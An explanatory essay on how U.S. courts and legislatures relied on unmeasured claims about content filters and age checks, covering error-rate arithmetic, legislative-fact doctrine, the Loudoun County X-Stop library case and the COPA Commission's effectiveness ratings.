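# Untested claims about automated safeguards in courts and legislatures, and what measurement later found

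## What it means for a safeguard to work, and how courts and legislatures learn facts

An automated safeguard is software meant to stop harmful content or conduct without a person deciding each case. Examples include web filters that block pornography, scanners that search private messages for child abuse material, age checks on websites, and the guardrails that companies build around AI models. Since the second half of the 1990s, when Congress first tried to keep sexual material on the internet away from children, judges and lawmakers have based decisions on claims that such software works, often before anyone had measured how many mistakes it made. Some legislatures required a safeguard because they believed these claims, and some courts that believed them blocked a law, reasoning that a filter on the family computer might protect children as well as a criminal ban would while restricting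 less speech.

Evaluating a claim like that takes a little arithmetic about errors and some knowledge of how judges and lawmakers form beliefs about facts. That process is less orderly than most people suppose.

### Two kinds of error

A filter or scanner can let through material it should have stopped (underblocking) or stop material that was acceptable (overblocking). Engineers call the corresponding rates the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of stopped material that should have been stopped.

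- Underblocking rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items
- Overblocking rate = acceptable items stopped ÷ all acceptable items
- Precision = harmful items stopped ÷ all items stopped

A company can measure the underblocking and overblocking rates on a few thousand examples without knowing anything about the traffic its product will filter, because the first rate is calculated only from harmful items and the second only from acceptable ones. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of everything the software examines that is targeted material.

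Take a scanner that reads a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both figures sound respectable. Here is what happens to the messages:

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%. Anyone who opens the flagged messages will read roughly 111 innocent ones for every harmful one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *u* the underblocking rate and *o* the overblocking rate,

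precision = *b*(1 − *u*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *b*)*o*]

When *b* is small, the second term dominates the denominator. If one in ten of a million messages were harmful, the same scanner would make 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. To get even half of its flags right at the original base rate, while still catching 90% of the harmful messages, it would need an overblocking rate near 0.009%, or about one wrong flag per 11,000 acceptable messages.

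Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of items handled correctly, is a poor guide when the target is rare. The scanner above handles 99% of messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would handle 99.99% correctly.

One error rate quoted without the other is not much better. Many safeguards have an adjustable threshold, and an operator who lowers it to catch more harmful items usually stops more acceptable ones too. A filter that blocks the whole internet has an underblocking rate of zero. How much overblocking is tolerable depends on what follows a flag. A wrong flag does far more harm if it sends a name to the police than if it sends a message to a second, better check.

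### What "95% effective" can mean

Suppose a company tells a legislative committee that its filter is "95% effective." The figure probably comes from a test set, a collection of pages that someone has already labeled as harmful or harmless. It could mean either that the filter blocked 95% of the harmful pages or that it classified 95% of all the pages correctly. Either way, the result depends on who chose the pages, how old they were and how closely they resembled the borderline material that causes most of the problems. Test sets also tend to contain a much higher share of harmful pages than real traffic does, because a tester who sampled pages at random might take a long time to find a harmful one. As a result, the filter's precision, the share of blocked pages that are actually harmful, will look far better on the test set than in real use.

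A filter's accuracy in use can differ from its accuracy in testing. Live traffic includes new kinds of material, and some users try to get past the filter. A school may install an older version than the one the company tested, with different settings. The filter also has no effect on computers where nobody has switched it on.

Lawmakers who require filters want fewer children to see pornography, and only an outcome measurement, a study of whether the harm falls when the safeguard is in use, can establish that they succeeded. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful pages on a test set and 80% of those that children actually try to open at home, and half of families install it. If attempts are spread evenly across families, the filter stops 40% of them. Exposure falls by less than 40%, because some of the children it stops will then use a phone without a filter.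 A salesman could still truthfully advertise the 95% figure. Test results can also understate a filter's benefit. A leaky filter that any determined teenager can defeat might still spare younger children most of their accidental encounters.

### How a factual claim reaches the people who decide

The most demanding way to learn facts is a trial, where witnesses testify under oath and the other side cross-examines them. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, Judge Reed (2007) decided a challenge to the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 federal law against commercial web material that was harmful to minors and accessible to them. The trial ran from October 23 to November 20, 2006. Both sides called experts, and Reed's findings cite the transcript or an exhibit nearly line by line. However, not all of the facts went through cross-examination. Much of the background came from the parties'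 joint exhibit, and Reed took judicial notice of the wide use of computers in homes, schools, hotels and libraries, meaning that he accepted it without proof.

When both sides sign a stipulation, a statement that neither will dispute a given fact, the court normally accepts it. This saves time when the fact is the number of computers on the internet. But if the fact is that a safeguard works, and both sides find this convenient, the claim enters the record when no one involved wants to test it.

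Legislatures gather facts less formally than courts do. Members invite witnesses to a committee hearing, where they submit written statements and answer questions for a few minutes. No opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and no rule of evidence excludes unreliable figures. A legislature can also appoint a commission to study a question in more depth, as Congress did in the 1998 act. A Supreme Court opinion later cited that commission's scores for filters.

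When someone challenges a law, a court has to decide how far to trust the facts the legislature relied on. Parker (2013) surveyed the Supreme Court's cases on this question and called the doctrine "chaotic, unprincipled, and in need of reform." The justices sometimes defer to the legislature's factual judgments and sometimes review them independently, even under a test that is supposed to be deferential.

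Factual claims can also enter a case after the trial. Groups that are not parties may file friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs, many of them to supply facts. *The Trouble With Amicus Facts* (Larsen 2014) found that 61 of the 79 cases in the Supreme Court's 2012–2013 term drew at least one amicus brief citing factual studies or data. Over five years, one in five of the justices' citations to amicus briefs supported a factual claim. The parties' own briefs contested fewer than a third of these claims, and more than two thirds of the time the justice cited only the amicus brief, not an underlying study. Among the sources Larsen checked, some were studies paid for by the groups that cited them, and others were "on file with" the group and unavailable to the public. Cecil has proposed amending the Supreme Court's rules to require that briefs highlight new factual assertions, which would at least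 show the justices which claims no trial court had examined.

Judges also do their own research. In *The Adversarial Myth*, Gorod (2011) describes an oral argument over an Arizona campaign finance law in which Chief Justice Roberts said he had checked a state commission's website that morning to learn the law's purpose. The lawyer was able to start answering before another justice interrupted, but in many cases the parties never learn that a judge has looked something up. Gorod concludes that facts appeals courts find for themselves are generally not tested at all.

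### Legislative facts

This looseness has a legal explanation. In 1942 the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished adjudicative facts, which concern the parties (who did what, when, and with what intent), from legislative facts, which are general facts that help settle a question of law or policy. For example, whether a particular website asked its visitors for a credit card last March is an adjudicative fact, while how often credit card checks keep minors out across all websites is a legislative fact. A filter's error rates are also legislative facts when a law's validity depends on them.

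Rule 201 of the federal *Rules of Evidence*, in force since 1975, limits judicial notice to facts that are not open to reasonable dispute. It covers only adjudicative facts. The advisory committee that drafted it deliberately left out legislative facts, borrowing Davis's argument that judge-made law "would stop growing" if judges could think only about indisputable facts. Its example was a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court kept the old rule against one spouse testifying against the other, on the ground that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That claim was open to dispute, but the committee thought it would be intolerable to forbid the justices to consider it. The committee therefore rejected any requirement that legislative facts be indisputable or formally found, but left judges free to take evidence where that seemed appropriate. Dyk (2023) also reads the committee's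 notes as applying the traditional processes of fact-finding to facts about the parties and not to legislative facts.

*Rethinking Legislative Facts* (Proctor, 2024) traces a century of changes in how courts handle such facts. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination wanted to present evidence that vaccines were dangerous. The Supreme Court found no error in excluding it. The law needed only a reasonable basis, and the common belief in vaccination, backed by high medical authority, supplied one whether or not the belief was correct. As judges began to scrutinize laws more closely, they wanted better information, and by 1934, in a dispute over milk prices, the Court was sending contested economic facts back to a trial court for proof. Davis's article and then Rule 201 moved practice away from requiring such proof.

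The law is unsettled on whether appeals courts must defer to a trial judge's findings about general facts. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court doubted that they owe any deference on whether juries without opponents of the death penalty convict more often. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), it deferred on whether a sedative would keep a prisoner from feeling the drugs that kill him. Proctor finds the lower courts in disarray over which approach to follow. Blocher and Garrett (2023) observe in *Fact Stripping* that the Supreme Court increasingly reverses lower courts over factual disagreements. Fisher testified to the Senate that appeals courts generally refuse new evidence about adjudicative facts but frequently consider it when the fact is legislative. So even if a trial judge spends a month learning how often filters fail, a higher court may replace the finding with a claim from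 a brief.

Davis had a point that judges should be allowed to reason under uncertainty, since a judge who waited for certainty about filters or marriages would never decide anything. But his argument doesn't justify treating an estimate as a measurement, and the procedure he inspired rarely requires a judge to say which one a ruling relies on.

### Why the expert evidence rules seldom help

American law has a test for scientific claims that, in principle, suits safeguards well. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that Rule 702 makes a federal trial judge the gatekeeper for expert testimony. The side offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five things for the judge to consider: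 whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, its known or potential rate of error, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 clarified that experts must not overstate what their methods support. Under this test, a judge should closely question an engineer who testifies that a filter "works" without giving an error rate.

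Engineers seldom face screening under Rule 702, because the rule governs witnesses in court. It doesn't cover committee witnesses or people who write commission reports or amicus briefs. If the parties stipulate to a fact, no witness is needed to prove it. Even at trial, the judge need not make findings under the rule unless a party objects. When experts on a safeguard do testify in a constitutional case, as they did before Reed, the rule can apply, but it doesn't stop an appeals court from later drawing on sources that were never screened.

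The difference in treatment depends more on the type of case than on the kind of fact. *Daubert* concerned a general question, whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin causes birth defects. Faigman (2025) points out in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* that Davis's scheme classifies this question as adjudicative because the answer would decide a lawsuit between particular parties. An equally general question is classified as legislative, with much weaker procedural protection, when it arises in a challenge to a statute. Faigman would call general facts of this second sort "constitutional reviewable facts" and would not let two courts reach different answers about them, since a weedkiller's cancer risk, for example, is the same in Brooklyn as in Manhattan. He also doubts that judges use the *Daubert* factors well where they apply, and says lower courts tend to recite the list without working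 through it. He proposes that courts send expert reports to independent scientists for peer review.

His rule is harder to follow for software than for weedkiller. A chemical stays the same for decades, but a filter changes with every update, and the material it has to catch changes too. A sound finding about a filter's error rates can be out of date before the appeal is over.

### Who loses when nobody has measured

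When no one knows how well a safeguard works, a court decides the case by asking who had to prove what. In American free speech law, the answer often favors the safeguard. When a law restricts speech because of its content, challengers may point to the safeguard as a less restrictive alternative, meaning one that would reach the government's goal while burdening less lawful speech. The government must then prove that the alternative would be less effective than the law.

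In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), an earlier case on the Child Online Protection Act, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold. The law threatened commercial web publishers with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison but gave them a defense if they screened out minors, for instance by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed filters instead, which the Court accepted as a plausible alternative that restricted less speech. It held that the government had to show that filters worked worse than the law, not just that they had flaws, and that the challengers did not have to offer evidence that filters worked better. The government had not shown this, so the Court concluded that the challengers were likely to win.

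The trial court had found that nobody presented evidence on how often filters were "over- or underinclusive," so both the overblocking rate and the underblocking rate were unknown. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged "a serious gap in the evidence" about how well filters work. The Court held this gap against the government, and filters prevailed. Four years earlier, in a case about sexually explicit cable channels, the Court had ruled against the government in the same way, on a record that it said did not show which of two approaches worked better.

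A ruling of this kind means only that the government did not prove filters inferior. A judge could reach it without believing that filters work, or even that they work better than the law. But the 2004 opinion went further and called filters "likely more effective" than the statute. Apart from the commission's scores, its reasons were mostly about reach. One witness had estimated that 40% of material harmful to minors came from overseas, beyond the statute's reach. Filters could also cover e-mail, and some minors had their own credit cards. These are fair points, but effectiveness also depends on how much of the material within reach is stopped. A law that stopped all of the domestic 60% would beat a filter that examined everything and missed half. No real law would stop all of it, but the comparison still depends on the filter's underblocking rate, which nobody had supplied.

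Putting the burden of proof on the government is a defensible way to decide who bears the risk when the facts are uncertain. The Court worried that speakers facing prison would censor themselves, and that almost any restriction could survive if the government had only to show that it did some good on top of existing rules. The majority rejected the objection that filters were not a real alternative to the law because Congress could not force families to use them. It answered that Congress could encourage their use, and that courts should not presume that well-informed parents will fail to act. The majority also treated the outcome in this case as provisional. It noted that the trial court's findings were more than five years old, that the number of internet hosts had since grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million, and that a full trial would let both sides update the evidence. But this rule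 gives the challengers little incentive to measure how well filters work, since they can win without doing so, and the makers of the filters are not parties to the case.

In 2004, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Missing evidence about an alternative therefore counts against the law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-check law. Under that test, a law need only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, so an unmeasured alternative is much less likely to defeat it.

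## 1989 to 2000: early claims about blocking technology in Congress and the courts

In 1989, the Supreme Court considered a federal ban on indecent commercial phone messages, known as dial-a-porn, in *Sable Communications v. FCC*. Before the ban, the Federal Communications Commission had tried to keep children off these lines with controls such as credit card payment and access codes. The government argued that only a total ban would work because enterprising teenagers would get past the controls. The Court replied that nobody had tested the controls over time and that "for all we know" they might work very well. It ruled against the ban on indecent messages because the record held no evidence of how effective the controls were.

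In 1998 the House Commerce Committee recommended the bill that became the Child Online Protection Act. When it quoted the passage in House Report 105-775, it left out those four words, which were an admission of ignorance, and so presented the remark as a finding that the controls worked. The bill's defense for web publishers relied on controls of the same kind. Reed pointed out the omission in finding 136 of his 2007 opinion, more than eight years after the law passed. Even a real finding would have been weak support, because it would have concerned telephone calls and not websites.

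In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, Congress's first internet law. The decision rested partly on a claim that a safeguard was missing. As federal trial judge Brinkema summarized it in *Mainstream Loudoun v. Bd. of Trustees of Loudoun* (1998), providers had no way to keep minors from seeing the material, so a law against showing it to minors in effect banned it for everyone. The Court called this burden on adults unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives "would be at least as effective." Taken literally, that test requires measuring the effects of both the law and the alternatives, but a court that blocks a law before anyone enforces it can only predict the law's effect.

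### X-Stop comes to Loudoun County

One of the first lawsuits over a public library's filter began in Loudoun County, Virginia. On October 20, 1997, the library's board of trustees voted 5–4 to put blocking software on every public internet terminal, for adults as well as children. The board wanted to keep out child pornography, obscenity and material that Virginia law deems harmful to juveniles, and to prevent a sexually hostile environment in its branches. The library director had objected, and a staff survey had found no other public library in the state that required a filter. After a residents' group called Mainstream Loudoun sued, the board conceded both facts in its *Answer to Mainstream Complaint* (1998), filed by its law firm, Venable.

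The director chose X-Stop, a product of the Log-On Data Corporation in California. Log-On said that it drew up the library edition's list of blocked sites according to the *Miller* standard, the Supreme Court's definition of obscenity, and that this edition did not block legitimate art or education sites or even soft pornography. Under *Miller*, material is obscene if it is prurient, patently offensive and without serious value. The Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of filters, objects that no software can predict what a particular community will find patently offensive.

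Wallace tested the claim and published his results about two weeks before the board voted. He used a version of X-Stop that Log-On was distributing in July 1997. *Self-proclaimed library-friendly product blocks Quakers, free speech and gay sites* reported that it blocked the websites of the Quakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Association of University Women and the AIDS Quilt, as well as a page on the history of banned books. Wallace opposed library filters, and his online magazine later joined the lawsuit, but anyone with a copy of the software could repeat his test.

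Log-On found candidates for its list with an array of computers called Mudcrawler, which it advertised as visiting 2,757,000 sites an hour. Mudcrawler used 44 secret criteria. Vendors generally treated such criteria as trade secrets, as the ACLU noted in the complaint it filed for several website owners. Michael Bradshaw, Log-On's former chief executive, testified that a person reviewed every site before it went on the list. By 1998 the list held about 80,000 sites. At a minute each, one person could review that many in about 33 working weeks, so his claim could have been true. But domain names change hands, so a review can go out of date. When the Censorware Project, a group critical of filters, retested X-Stop in 1999, it found that the list included the sites of the chocolate maker Godiva and a seller of physics toys, most likely because pornographers had once owned their domain names.

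Bradshaw also agreed under oath that Log-On did not try to apply a legal test and was not able to. This contradicted the company's central claim, which was gone from its website by 2001.

The board's own statements were also inconsistent. Its answer to the complaint asserted that its policy did not block sexually explicit material that the Constitution protects, but admitted that no one could design software that filtered only unprotected material. Timmerman (1998), the library's technical services director, acknowledged in *Declaration of Cindy Timmerman in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that any filter would block some sites it should not and miss others that it should block.

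### Which lawful sites it blocked

On February 2, 1998, Timmerman also swore that the library's terminals did not block the Quakers, the university women's association, a Yale biology page or a page of the AIDS Quilt. That day an ACLU lawyer visited a branch and could not reach all or part of eight sites whose owners or contributors wanted to join the lawsuit, including one run by the women's association. Library staff tried the eight sites four days later and found three blocked: the Safer Sex Page, a list of books for gay and lesbian teenagers, and the Renaissance Transgender Association. The board conceded that none of the three broke its rules.

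Brinkema saw no contradiction between the two visits. Log-On updated its list daily and websites kept changing, so neither visit could show what the filter would do a week later. The booklist that staff found blocked on February 6, for example, had been open on February 2.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also cited blocks on a Beanie Babies page and Kentucky's state tax forms. In Venable's *Defendant's Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff/Intervenors Motion for Summary Judgment* (1998), the board said that X-Stop was still in development when staff first tried it. According to the board, a reinstallation had switched on a feature that blocked words, and a server failure had sent some branches the wrong list, which covered categories such as "alternative journals." The board said that an update had fixed these faults by April 19, 1998. The faults may explain many of the early examples, but in September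 a library patron, Loren Kropat, reported blocks on an optician, a profile of Edinburgh and a catering company called Let's Have an Affair.

### What the library's 67% counts

People For the American Way announced in a press release, *Virginia Parents Ask Court to Stop Loudoun County Library's Internet Censorship*, that the library's own test had found that 67% of blocked sites contained nothing the policy covered. The advocacy group's foundation supplied some of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

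The 67% is a share of the sites that X-Stop blocked, so it implies a precision of 33%, not an overblocking rate of 67%. The figure is one side's account of a test, since People For the American Way did not say how many sites the staff had tested or how they chose them, and Brinkema did not mention it in her ruling. The board acknowledged that X-Stop had wrongly blocked some sites in staff testing but said that it had overblocked less than any other product tested.

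David Burt, the board's expert and a librarian who ran a website promoting filters, obtained much better results in July 1998. He picked 50 sites he considered likely to be obscene and 50 that were provocative but not obscene, then ran four filters on all 100. The second group had ten sites each of soft pornography, fine art nudes, nude celebrities, safe sex advice and other information about sexuality. The table converts his results into error rates and adds the precision they imply.

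| Filter | Underblocking rate | Overblocking rate | Precision on this test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberPatrol | 6% | 40% | 70% |
| I-Gear | 20% | 42% | 66% |
| SurfWatch | 2% | 54% | 64% |
| X-Stop | 14% | 8% | 91% |

The same software can have a precision of 91% on one set of sites and 33% on another. Burt judged half of his sites to be obscene. If only about one in 23 had been, the same error rates would have produced a precision of 33%. The staff may also have used an earlier version of X-Stop and a different kind of site, so no one can say how much of the gap is due to the share of obscene sites.

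Burt's test supports the board's narrower claim that X-Stop overblocked less than some of its rivals, at least on sites about sex and nudity. It is poor evidence of how often the filter made mistakes in the library. X-Stop blocked four of his 50 acceptable sites. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and Burt chose the sites himself. He also sorted them by his own definition of obscenity, which differed from the legal one. Because every acceptable site in his sample dealt with sex or nudity, the test could not have detected the blocking of a Quaker site or a tax form.

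The plaintiffs also made an untested claim. Their expert Michael Welles, a systems engineer, calculated that no existing technology could search the web for sites to block. He assumed that a crawler would have to try 65,536 ports, or connection points, on each of about 4.3 billion internet addresses. In his deposition he admitted that these assumptions were flawed. Many of the addresses were unavailable to websites, and the sites at issue used only one or two ports.

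Later tests of X-Stop mostly counted mistaken blocks, as the 67% figure does. In January 2000 Peacefire, a student group opposed to filters, examined the first 50 addresses on the block list that ended in .edu, the domain of American universities. It judged 24 of them obvious errors and another ten marginal. Pornography is presumably rarer on university sites than elsewhere, so a smaller share of the whole list may have been wrong.

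### Why the board could not leave the decision to a vendor

The board's main defense was that librarians, not Log-On, made the final decisions. Venable described the vendor's list as a preliminary step. When staff learned of a question about a site, they reviewed the site under the library's policy, and they had reviewed more than 172 sites this way. The firm also argued that the plaintiffs' alternatives, such as prosecuting offenders, would take effect only after someone had displayed illegal material, whereas a filter could prevent the display. Patrons who wanted unfiltered access could drive less than six miles to a library in the next county. Because the two sides disagreed about how accurate X-Stop was, the firm asked for a full trial. Venable (1998) had earlier reported that the court had set one for October 14.

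On November 23, 1998, Brinkema ruled for the plaintiffs on the written record, without a trial. The librarians had reviewed about 0.2% of the blocked sites, so the vendor's decision was final for nearly all the others. Log-On had refused to tell the library its criteria, and the library director had never seen the list. Brinkema held that a public body cannot escape its constitutional duty by "contracting out its decisionmaking to a private entity." The Constitution requires officials who restrict speech in advance to follow standards that a court can review. The board's only standards were the broad categories in its policy, which Log-On did not apply.

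The procedure for unblocking a site did not fix this problem. A patron had to submit a written request with a name and a reason. Staff had no deadline and no duty to report the outcome, and the policy did not provide for judicial review. The board replied that it had granted all eleven requests. Brinkema answered that making people petition the government for disfavored material deters them from asking, and cited a patron who had felt too intimidated to ask. The board's record also counts against the filter, because the library lifted every block that a patron formally challenged.

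Brinkema also found too little evidence that the library needed a filter at all. The board could cite one complaint at another Virginia library and reports of trouble at three libraries elsewhere. Burt had e-mailed several thousand librarians asking about sexual harassment complaints linked to the internet and received no serious responses. The board also had not tried less restrictive measures. Brinkema listed privacy screens, casual monitoring by staff, filters on only some terminals, and filters that adults could have turned off. Citing *Sable*, she faulted the board for not testing any of them over time. Her own evidence that privacy screens would help was a letter from one librarian, who wrote that they "work great." That was enough under the rule that puts the burden of proof on the government.

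Brinkema found the policy unconstitutional as written because it held adults to limits meant for children. X-Stop's error rates did not affect the result, since the policy would have failed even if the filter had applied it without error. She did not decide whether X-Stop was the least restrictive filter on the market, treating that question as moot. In early December the board approved a new policy that, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, let adults decide whether to use the filter and let parents decide for their children.

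### Blocking a cable channel on request

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court considered another choice left to parents. Cable operators scrambled sexually explicit channels, but pictures or sound sometimes leaked into the homes of people who had not subscribed. Congress had ordered operators to scramble these channels completely or confine them to hours when children were unlikely to be watching. A milder section of the same law required operators to block a channel for any household that asked. The government argued that this would not protect enough children, because it depended on parents to act.

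The Court refused to presume that blocking on request would be ineffective. The government had to prove it, and pointing out that parents had to make a request or that the system might sometimes fail was not enough. Parents who knew about the option might well use it. Counting requests cannot settle whether blocking on request is effective either, because a household that never asks may not know that it can, may have no children, or may receive no stray signal. To tell these reasons apart, someone would have to inform parents properly and then see what they did.

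In 2004 the Court extended this confidence in parents to internet filters. When a cable operator fully blocks a channel, nothing on it gets through, so the main uncertainty is how many parents will ask for blocking. Filters add a further doubt because they can misclassify pages even when parents have switched them on.

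## 2000 to 2004: the commission scores behind the Supreme Court's view of filters

Congress wrote the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) to answer the objections that had led the Supreme Court to strike down the Communications Decency Act, its first attempt to keep sexual material on the internet away from minors. COPA applied only to the World Wide Web, and only to people who posted material as a regular business. It covered material that met a version of the *Miller* obscenity test rewritten to apply to minors, defined as anyone under 17. Publishers who intentionally broke the law risked a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. They could avoid conviction by proving that they had required a credit card, an adult access code, a digital certificate of age or some other reasonable check.

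The House Committee on Commerce's *Child Online Protection Act* (1998) includes Congress's finding that a ban combined with such defenses was the most effective means then available. Even the pornography industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, told a House subcommittee in 1998 that the proposed checks were "effective and appropriate," though it later challenged the Texas age-check law that reached the Supreme Court in 2025. The act also created a commission to study which methods protected children, so Congress chose a method before the commission had compared them.

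The commission had few resources. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Commission on Online Child Protection*, congressional leaders appointed 16 members from outside government, and three federal agencies each sent a representative. DeRosier, a member from Rocky Mountain College in Montana, recalled having no federal funding and only seven months between the first meeting in March 2000 and the report that October. The commission learned mainly from hearings. *Panel to Address Online Protection for Children*, an InternetNews.com story, listed three two-day hearings around the country and a fourth planned for October 4 and 5 at America Online's offices. The COPA Commission (2000) presented its final report to Congress on October 20.

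### Fifteen opinions on a scale of 0 to 10

When the Supreme Court kept COPA on hold in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), it wrote that the commission had "unambiguously found that filters are more effective than age-verification requirements." It cited four effectiveness scores from the commission's report: 7.4 for filters on an internet provider's servers, 6.5 for filters on a home computer, 5.9 for age checks using an ID from an independent company, and 5.5 for credit card checks.

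These scores are averages of the opinions of fifteen commissioners, who rated how well each method prevented children from reaching material harmful to minors, from 0 (ineffective) to 10 (completely effective). Some commissioners gave no number for a few methods. The COPA Commission (2000) compiled the ratings in a draft dated October 24, four days after it delivered its report. The averages match the four figures that the Court cited.

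| Method | Total of ratings ÷ number of raters | Mean | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server filters using lists of sites | 111 ÷ 15 | 7.4 | 6 to 9 |
| Home filters using lists of sites | 98 ÷ 15 | 6.5 | 4 to 9 |
| Age checks using an independent ID | 89 ÷ 15 | 5.9 | 2 to 9 |
| Age checks using a credit card | 83 ÷ 15 | 5.5 | 2 to 9 |
| Filters using content analysis | 75 ÷ 14 | 5.4 | 2 to 10 |

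(One commissioner gave both kinds of age check "9+," which counts here as 9.)

The Court did not mention the filters in the last row. These filters read the text of a page as it loads and decide whether to block it, so they can catch pages that nobody has yet put on a list. One commissioner answered "Unknown" for this method, and the other fourteen rated it slightly below credit card checks on average and further below independent IDs. The commissioners therefore rated filters above age checks only when they used lists. Products could combine the two techniques, as X-Stop did in Loudoun County when its word-blocking feature was on, and a parent buying a filter could not easily have known which score applied to it.

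The scale had no units, so an average of 7.4 does not mean that server filters were 74% effective, and one person's 7 might be another's 5. Comparing each commissioner's own ratings avoids part of this problem. Nine of the fifteen rated server filters above independent IDs, three rated them equal and three rated them lower. Nine rated server filters above credit cards, and the other six rated the two equal. These are only opinions, but they support the Court's statement fairly well.

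Seven commissioners rated home filters above independent IDs, two rated them equal and six rated them lower. The median rating was 6 for both. Home filters had the higher average by 0.6, which is a total of nine points across fifteen commissioners. Six of those points came from Schrader, the chief executive of the internet company PSINet, who gave home filters a 9 and independent IDs a 3. The gap falls to 0.2 without his ratings and grows to 1.0 without those of Vradenburg, who gave home filters a 4 and independent IDs a 9. A difference that depends so heavily on who took part is hard to call unambiguous.

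This weakness matters because the Court's argument that filters restrict less speech relied partly on home filters, which the Court noted that adults with children could turn off on their own computers. The higher score of 7.4 was for server filters, which an internet provider runs. The commissioners also rated each method's harm to First Amendment values, with 10 as the worst, but the Court did not use those ratings. They average 2.1 for home filters, 3.9 for server filters, 4.5 for credit cards and 5.6 for independent IDs. The commissioners thus agreed with the Court that filters burdened speech less, but they rated server filters, which they thought most effective, as only modestly less harmful than credit card checks.

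### What the commissioners were rating

The commissioners considered both how effective each method was in 2000 and its "near-term potential effectiveness," according to the COPA Commission's *Technologies and Methods*, so a high score could reflect current performance or optimism about future performance. They also assumed a high-quality example of each method rather than a particular product. A family that bought an ordinary filter, or a website that bought an ordinary age check, might therefore get worse results.

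Some of the categories were very broad. The credit card category included both sites that confirmed the card was valid and its holder was an adult, and sites that accepted a number without verifying it. The first kind of site would stop many more children than the second. This may be one reason the ratings ran from 2 to 9, though the commissioners seldom wrote down their reasons.

It is also unclear how the commissioners treated families that would never install a filter. The questionnaire defined filtering as voluntary, and the commissioners separately rated how easy each method was to find and use, so a commissioner could have scored a filter's effectiveness only for homes that had one. Similarly, some commissioners may have marked age checks down because foreign websites would ignore an American law. If so, their scores already included that problem, which the Court counted as a separate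 reason to prefer filters.

The Court needed to compare COPA with filters, but nobody rated COPA. The commissioners rated age checks in one question and increased prosecution in another, while the statute combined an age check with the threat of prison. They also rated each method as it would work "when used along with other related technologies and methods." A commissioner who believed that filters and age checks worked best together could have given both an 8, and those scores would not measure how well families would do with filters alone.

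The commission's own conclusion was closer to this view. International Information Programs' *Congressional Commission Report on Children's Online Protection* (2000) reprints the executive summary, in which the members concluded that no single technology or method would effectively protect children. They recommended a mix of public education, tools for families, more enforcement of existing law and voluntary action by industry, including steps by pornographers to restrict minors' access.

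Commissioners disagreed about what their scores implied. Hughes, an author on children's internet safety, wrote that the commission had found customizable filters "very effective" against both American and foreign material, and that the report "fully complements COPA." Flores, a lawyer and former prosecutor, thought the findings supported Congress's choice of credit cards and adult IDs as defenses, since both had "ranked high in their effectiveness." Their readings favor the statute that the Court used the scores against. Another member, in a statement published with the COPA Commission's report, took the report as advice to enforce existing obscenity laws because new laws on material harmful to minors would not survive in court.

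Many of the raters had taken sides on the policy. Schrader compared COPA with other "magic bullet" laws. Berman, who gave home filters an 8 and independent IDs a 3, was later counsel on a friend-of-the-court brief to the Supreme Court opposing the law. Business ties did not always predict the ratings. Hughes thanked a corporate client, FamilyClick, in her statement, yet she rated age checks at least as highly as the two kinds of list-based filter. None of this was improper, since Congress wanted people with experience in the field and chose them for a range of views, but it means the average scores depended on who was invited.

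### A questionnaire for vendors and no product tests

The commission sent a separate questionnaire to companies that sold filtering, labeling and rating products. It wrote to firms listed in an online directory called GetNetWise, gave copies to anyone who asked, and encouraged commissioners to pass the form to their contacts. The COPA Commission's *Compilation of Matrices on Filtering, Labeling, and Rating Technologies* (2000) arranges the answers over 136 pages so that readers can compare products question by question. Companies filled in the answers themselves, so the compilation was a useful catalog of what they offered but not a technical study.

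The commission did not check the scores. Flores wrote that the lack of federal money had made it "impossible to conduct independent evaluations of technologies or industry claims." His statement appeared with the final report, so anyone who looked up the scores could also have learned that they were not based on tests. In the same statement, he nevertheless wrote that improvements in accuracy had made past criticisms of filters invalid, and that users no longer had reason to fear that filters would block a recipe for chicken breast casserole or directions to Middlesex County. He based this on testimony from librarians, parents and executives, including some from companies that made the products.

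DeRosier thought more highly of the commission's work and wrote that its recommendations came from "hard evidence." That may be fair for some of them. For example, the commission heard from police officers, who are well placed to know how few obscenity cases they could pursue. But a witness who has used a filter for a year can't give its underblocking rate, because a parent or librarian rarely learns about the pages that got through without complaint. Measuring that rate requires assembling a test set and counting the pages the filter fails to block.

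The commissioners knew that someone still had to find out how well filters worked. In September 2000 the Associated Press' *Antismut group readies report* (2000) described a plan to recommend an independent bureau that would review filtering software. The commission's final report, which the Court cited as proof that filters worked better, asked for resources to evaluate child-protection technologies independently and to tell the public what they could do.

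### How the Court used the scores

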